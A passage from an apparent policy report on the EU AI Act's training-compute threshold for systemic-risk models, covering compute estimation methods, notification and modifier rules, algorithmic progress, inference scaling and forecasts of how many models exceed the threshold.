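DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed. Assuming 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, the hardware method gives

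(9.59 × 10^9) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about 15% above the architecture estimate.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider with mixed formats use the peak for the smallest one, as a cautious choice. At 40% utilisation, that would double the estimate to 7.6 × 10^24. But 40% of the 16-bit peak is only 20% of the 8-bit peak, so a provider must multiply its utilisation figure by the same peak speed used to calculate that figure.

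Both examples cover mainly pre-training. A full count would also include the compute used for later training stages and for generating any private synthetic data, but neither developer has published enough for an outsider to calculate it. Llama is already above the threshold, so the omission could hardly matter there. DeepSeek-V3 would need another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the threshold, about twice what its pre-training took.

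### How far honest counts can differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a provider with an architecture estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 could easily have a hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25.

They propose requiring both figures and using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Llama this gives 4.1 × 10^25. Their annex has "harmonic mean" instead, but for two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by about 1%. The Commission did not adopt this requirement, so a provider near the threshold can report whichever method it considers more accurate. A regulator that wants comparable totals would do better to ask for both, since a developer planning a run on this scale has the inputs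 for each.

Because of the 30% margin, a reported estimate near the threshold can fall on the opposite side from the true total. If a provider reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be just over 10^25, and if it reports 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be just under. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a provider with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify, though it must keep tracking its total.

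The short formula ignores part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, and this work grows with the length of the text. For Llama, the effect was about 6%, since only about 5% of its training used very long texts. The European Commission limits the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. As worded, this excludes almost nothing, because one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is about 11,000, and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites, applied the condition to the model's width, the size of its internal representation of each token. Llama's width is 16,384, so it would pass that test only narrowly at its longest inputs.

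Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token by a third, from six to eight. The Commission does not count this repeated work, so a provider that uses the hardware method must check whether its utilisation figure includes it.

Synthetic data can have a much larger effect. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generating model, and training on a token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If the two models are the same size and the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, more than three times as many as training on it. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on human text and 1.5 × 10^24 to train on such synthetic data, which took another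 5 × 10^24 to generate. The Commission's rules include the generation, so the total is 1.25 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues' rules exclude it, so the total is 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission's rules would also exclude it if the data were publicly accessible, so whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on whether someone published the dataset.

The Commission's wording also covers private data bought from another company. The buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded, in which case it would have to estimate the number and explain its method.

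The Commission's count and that of Erben and colleagues differ most when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds up the compute for all ten and gets 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest and get 2 × 10^24. They reason that the combination mostly draws on abilities the separate models already have, but admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by joining one large model with several slightly smaller ones. The Commission's sum probably overstates how capable the combined model is, but it is still the safer rule for a first filter because wrongly excluding a model is harder to correct than wrongly including one.

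Future methods may make the unit harder to apply. In models with one-bit parameters, additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, which would cut an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24. But they derive this number from the energy the operations consume, and the Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so a provider that used the lower number today would probably be undercounting.

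### Notifying the Commission

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that its training compute will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations, even if training has not finished. The Commission therefore expects the provider to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The estimate must include any later training stages the provider is planning.

The notification states the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. For Llama 3.1 405B, the explanation could be as short as the calculation above, with the sources of the inputs and an allowance for fine-tuning. The AI Office has practical guidance on what to send, according to a Commission notice reposted in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI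 models* by SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for AI.

If the estimate falls short of the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected use of compute for as long as the model exists. For example, a company might release a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The two-week notification period begins as soon as the company knows that the additional training will take the total past 10^25. The Commission evidently counts training after release, although the Act's preamble refers to computation "prior to deployment", which might suggest that the count stops at release.

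It is less clear when a provider "knows" that a model will cross the line. Erben and colleagues describe how certainty grows during development:

| Stage | Time before training | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | The most compute it could use |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Rough size and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested design and better estimates |
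| Committing resources | A few days to 2 weeks | Final configuration |

They favour notification when the company commits its resources, because by then the estimate is reliable and most of the money is still unspent. Their summary places this commitment three to four weeks before training, somewhat earlier than their table does, which shows how little outsiders know about these schedules. A company that updates one model continuously may have no such moment, so they suggest that it notify when it commits to a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

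A regulator can learn little about danger from an early notification, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues would therefore add a second, more detailed report after training and a third when the model is final. In the first notification, they would also ask for more than the Commission does, including the type and number of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the size of the dataset. An official could use these inputs to repeat the calculation.

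A provider should in any case keep a record of its calculations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

### When someone modifies a model

After a model's first training run, developers usually fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with others or release new versions, so the provider needs to know which computation belongs to which model. The European Commission treats everything that the same provider, or someone acting for it, does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model. Renaming an update therefore does not restart the count. According to Orrick, this applies even to fine-tuning that specialises the model.

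Under the broad view, if a provider distils its own large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), the student may be a later stage of the same model and so have already crossed the threshold. Yet the counting rules let the provider leave out the teacher's training compute even when teacher and student are the same model. The guidelines do not settle how these two rules apply together.

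When another company modifies a model, the European Commission considers that company, called a downstream modifier, to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its FAQ says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

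One third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained all the parameters further would need about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount, to reach this level. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 3% of the amount required.

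The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion additional tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models but missed thorough changes to small ones.

A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. These substitutes are usually stricter than one third of the actual compute. For Llama, the substitute would be about a quarter of that amount. For DeepSeek-V3, one third of the actual compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the substitute would be about 33 times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to look for published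 parameter and token counts, and original providers could make this easier by disclosing the total compute.

If a modifier crosses the compute limit and the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. These heavier duties apply because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such extensive training would change the risks. The modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover what it changed.

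The notification duty appears to have a gap for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the second company's addition is only 31% of the original compute, so under the indicative one-third rule it is not the provider of a new model. The first company did not carry out or order the additional training, so neither company seems to have a duty to notify. The Commission could close the gap in a particular case, because the one-third rule is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly.

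It can also be unclear who modified a model, because many companies let customers fine-tune one through an online interface without handing over its parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If so, the compute used for fine-tuning would often count toward the original provider's total, even though the customer chose the training data.

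### Judging a modification by its effects

The Commission admits that few modifications may currently exceed one third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule's weakness is that a small amount of training can greatly change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using roughly 2% of the original compute. The experiment tested only one narrow skill, but similarly little training could also improve a dangerous skill, and that improvement alone would be enough to matter.

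*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, therefore proposed measuring the change in behaviour. The regulator, or the company that modified the model, would test the original and modified versions and compare the results in one of two ways.

One is to compare capability profiles. The tests give each model a level in four broad cognitive domains, and the distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

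d = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

If the original model scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, the differences sum to a distance of 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it adds up over successive changes. As long as a second modification does not reverse the effects of the first, the distance from the original to the final version equals the distances of the two steps added together, so a modifier could not make a large change look small by dividing it into stages.

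The other way is to compare individual answers. Two models can get the same share of questions right while succeeding and failing on different ones, and their capability profiles would not show it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, for multiple-choice tests:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option. Expected agreement is the level two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. Two good models will often agree because both are right. κ is 1 when the models agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than unrelated models would. With observed agreement of 0.9 and expected agreement of 0.8, κ is 0.5.

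Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are broad by definition. The results of comparing answers depend heavily on which questions are chosen, but this makes the method more useful for examining one field, such as knowledge of biological weapons. A modification that improved a model only in that field might barely change its general profile.

Pacchiardi and colleagues did not set a threshold for either measure. They consider that a policy decision, and say the regulator would first need data on how many modified models each possible threshold would capture. Without a threshold, a company cannot use the method to tell whether it has become a provider. Even with one, it would have to finish the modification first, whereas it can calculate one third of the original compute in advance. To reduce this burden, the researchers suggest looking for features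 of the training, such as its compute and the amount of data, that predict the change in behaviour. The one-third rule is such a predictor, but the Commission bases it on an expectation about large modifications, not on the kind of experiments they propose.

Fine-tuning might also make a model much more willing to help with an attack without changing what it knows. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the method for future work.

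## Allowing for algorithmic progress and compute spent at use

Training compute, even when counted exactly, does not determine how capable a model is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as its GPT-3 (2020). Yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out. Between 2020 and 2025, developers found better network designs, training methods and data. So the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP, the amount set by the threshold, keeps rising.

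Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a training run uses 10^24 FLOP and methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, its effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP relative to 2023. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better data, because researchers can rarely separate these from gains due to better algorithms.

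### The earlier estimate and the problem of scale

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text and started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate, and fitted that rate to the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of a little under three each year.

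Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data showed an efficiency gain of that size. Developers also introduced better methods and larger runs at the same time, so the effect of one could easily be mistaken for the effect of the other in the statistical analysis. The estimate covers only pre-training.

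Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of the period. The largest innovation was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. At small scale, all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, and at the compute budgets of 2023 it would have reached about 350-fold. A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. In total, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

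The study's largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. If the figures are roughly right, gains differed greatly between developers, which the average rate does not show. A developer training with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold over the whole period.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, when developers already used Transformers, so an average that begins in 2012 may be a poor guide to how quickly the threshold is becoming outdated.

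*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. In that case, researchers with little compute might find methods that suit small runs if they had enough reason to look.

### Newer and faster estimates

Studies of recent models mostly give higher rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It measures "catch-up", which is how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average was almost 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic commenting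 on the full post took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The same critic still expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, to fall about twelvefold within a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. According to Epoch AI's summary, the paper's main method shows the compute needed to reach a given capability falling sixfold each year. Anson Ho, first author of both this paper and the 2024 one, wrote that summary in February 2026. He now guesses that the rate is about tenfold once later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

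*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps explain why the estimates differ so much. It separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the estimate from 2024. But the compute used for the smallest model from a major developer that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold in about two years. Company techniques contributed about as much to that fall as shared progress did. A regulator worried about the first developer to reach a capability with little compute should therefore use a faster rate than one interested in the typical developer.

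Better data may also explain much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared newer model designs with newer collections of web text and found that the text made the bigger difference, although they call it naive to conclude that the design work mattered much less. Anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset, so these gains probably spread to small developers more easily than gains that appear only in huge training runs.

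The disagreement has not narrowed. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year for algorithmic progress, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 2024 estimate as one of its four inputs. The table shows how each rate would change the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed three years later |
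|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as three-year forecasts. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold yearly rate implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too large for two models with fairly similar designs.

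### One line that drifts in two directions

At a threefold rate the arithmetic is

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

so after three years a developer could reproduce the capability with a twenty-seventh of the original compute. The new model would be far below the threshold for systemic risk and only a little above 10^23, the figure at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At a sixfold rate it would be below that figure as well.

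Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold for a wider group of notable models. If the largest run in a given year takes 10^25 FLOP, then at four- to fivefold annual growth the largest run three years later takes between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. Real runs have followed a similar path. GPT-4 was the first to pass 10^25, in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in 2025.

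After three years, then, the threshold would have to be 27 times lower to cover every model as capable as the original one, or 64 to 125 times higher to cover only the leading models. If left unchanged, it misses new models that can do what worried legislators in the first place, and it includes models that have fallen well behind the best.

Growth in training compute may slow. Longer training runs have provided about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest run that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the big efficiency gains come with scale, slower growth in compute would also make the compute needed for a given capability fall more slowly.

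### Cheaper access for many, better performance for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains who benefits as training becomes more efficient. It looks at performance per dollar, which reflects both better algorithms and cheaper chips. An improvement lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each developer more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

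They illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each spend a constant amount. At first none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer's models have abilities that nobody else's have.

Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that growth would make a given capability about 90 times cheaper to reach after three years. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a 10^25 run at $7 million; three years later, the same capability would cost roughly $80,000.

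In practice, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, so their lead can grow even while older capabilities spread. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software has done almost perfectly since the early 2000s. Developers can also lose their lead if they publish a model's parameters or if someone steals them.

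Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". New dangers appear first in those developers' models, and the delay before others catch up gives society time to prepare, for instance by using the best models to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Preparation may not work where attack is easier than defence, which they fear could be true of biotechnology. Judging by the catch-up rates, the delay can be short. *The Closing Window* adds that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

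### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into what happens after pre-training. They use reinforcement learning to train models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When announcing o1, its first such model, OpenAI showed that accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computation the model used on each question.

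The Commission's rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not inference compute, which is the computation used to answer users. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference compute can matter. The trained program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without searching ahead. With the same training compute, it had a rating of 5,185, far above any human, when it searched through possible moves before choosing one.

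Epoch AI estimates that the change to reasoning improved language models' performance on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Its index of the most capable models available has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The change has also allowed a model trained with less compute to outperform one trained with more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet Ho, Denain and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the leading models.

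### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, asked what would happen to compute thresholds if developers scaled up inference in place of pre-training. Research on the trade-off suggests that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord's rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is

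effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude. Ord rounds the 6 × 10^26 figure to 10^27. By the same rule, the model would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

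Adding inference compute to the total also seems difficult, because the present rule classifies a model, whereas inference depends on what each user does with it. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, for example 10^24 FLOP alongside a main threshold of 10^26, but admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

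There are several replies, some of which Ord anticipated. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, so an older model may benefit little from most of a 10,000-fold increase. Extra inference helps most where a solution can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. It also has to be run for every answer, so a developer that relies on 100 times more inference can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. This limits how widely a dangerous ability could spread at first, but it gives less protection against an attacker who needs a great deal of computation for one important task. Costs are also falling, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year.

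Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that large models benefit from the same techniques. That reply holds for inference compute when everyone uses similar amounts, but not when one user runs thousands of times more than another.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes the position that has emerged since. Training thresholds remain useful for a first screening, but regulators also need rules for inference, with ways to monitor, verify and enforce them. This position includes most of Ord's point. The additional rules would help with the amplified 10^24 model only if they applied to models below the training threshold.

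Ord's essay started from the possibility that pre-training had stopped scaling up at about the size of GPT-4, but total training compute has continued to grow fivefold a year. Developers have increased inference compute as well as training compute, so the leading models are still well above the threshold. The main concern is that the threshold will miss capable models trained with less compute.

Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new version on the results. The compute used for this counts towards the EU threshold. Because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, Ord worried that a company could repeat this cycle many times internally and hold a far stronger model than anyone outside knew about. Early notification reduces this problem for models that a company intends to release, but not for models kept purely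 for research, which the Act excludes.

### How well compute predicts capability now

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that differences in training compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, and about 45% among major developers. Compute still has a strong effect, as they estimate that a model that scores 50% would score about 69% if its developer had used ten times the compute and changed nothing else.

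Compute matters more among the leading models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to scale. They derived this figure by breaking down the scores of the best models at the beginning and end of the period, so it is less certain than their result for all 809 models. It also predates most reasoning models, and their formula for compute leaves out the trial answers generated in reinforcement learning.

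*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used newer data on thousands of model versions from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, and checked whether limits fitted to older models still held for later ones. The limits held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, so the same pre-training compute still gave about the same upper limit on most of the tests. In mathematics the limit kept rising. The study is the best recent evidence for a compute threshold, but some benchmarks leave little room for improvement at the top, which can make a limit look stable, and mathematics is where reasoning helps most.

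Outsiders often have to guess how much compute the leading models of 2026 used, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on later training stages to establish a trend. A more capable model can also use less training compute than one released around the same time, even by the same company, as happened with GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues found that this is common. In their data, after adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25. Total compute varies much more, by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. A total of 10^22 FLOP is therefore still good evidence that a model is not among the most capable of its time, but 5 × 10^24 is weak evidence.

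## Setting the number and revising it

A regulator that wants to cover only the few most advanced models of the day has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it instead wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

### Choosing a purpose

Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre also proposed the counting rules, present this choice to the Commission as an open question. They would use the compute threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator would need good data on algorithmic efficiency to follow a fixed level of capability, and the experiments to measure it are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models. A lower threshold would also cover many older models that were trained with as much compute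 as a dangerous new one but are far less capable.

The Act mostly supports their choice. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and under Article 51(3), changes should make the threshold "reflect the state of the art". But the Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack can still do so after many better models appear.

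The attack may do less damage by then. Erben and colleagues point out that society can adapt to a capability, for instance because newer models help defend against it. A regulator who cares about a fixed level of harm rather than capability might therefore raise the threshold too, but only if defences have improved.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI, whose database most of the forecasts use, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from twelve developers, including OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (about 1.5 × 10^26). The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true numbers must be higher by now. For example, the list omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls the largest known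 training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The count is approximate even for mid-2025. When a developer had published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often inferred it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, although the model was trained with 7.9 × 10^24. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small overestimate could have put them above the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its entries as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

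Outsiders know even less about the models of 2026. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models in Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. Developers know their own figures because regulators require them. The AI Office receives the notifications, so it should have a better count than any outsider, and it could publish the total without revealing any company's figure.

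*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later training stages, and in many cases considerably less. A commenter replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", but thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

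### Forecasts to 2028

The forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 comes from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which also gives ranges and results for other thresholds. The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of numbers are running totals, and the last counts only the models released in that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
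|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute the world will use for AI. One published analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical data suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a weighting they admit is subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

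They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class of models one tenth as large. In their simulations, the largest run used from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. They drew models at random from each class until they had used up its share of the compute, counted how many exceeded each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times.

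The number of new models near the frontier hardly changes from year to year because it depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on how fast compute grows. In a typical simulation, the largest run takes about 16% of the year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it together take about 90%, which is between five and six times as much as the largest run. If the average model in this group is 0.4 times as large as the largest, the group has about 14 members. The number would rise if more companies could afford runs close to the largest.

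The number of models above a fixed threshold grows over time. In the median forecast, 23 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, 24 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, and 27 will exceed 10^27 by the end of 2028. To keep the running total at about 25, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker because they also used data from those years to fit the model. Some of the historical intervals were also wide. The interval for the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the observed number was 54.

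The forecast also differs from the number of models the AI Office will have to supervise. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the totals for the lower thresholds are probably too low. The forecast omits companies that modify existing models heavily enough to become providers themselves, but it includes models that developers offer only outside the EU.

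Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, then sampled models below it according to the historical distribution. The median was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, the figures were about 10 and 61. In an aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030, they were about 80 and 528. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, count as one model.

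Simple extrapolation gives much less information. Erben and colleagues fitted curves to the number of models above 10^25 FLOP and projected them to August 2026. Across their projections, the lowest bound was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.

Both forecasts for 10^26 date from spring 2025 and may now be too high. They assumed that companies would keep building larger models at the old rate, and Anthropic's figures suggest that at least one leading developer released most of its 2026 models without exceeding 10^26.

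### The number of companies and the size of the AI Office

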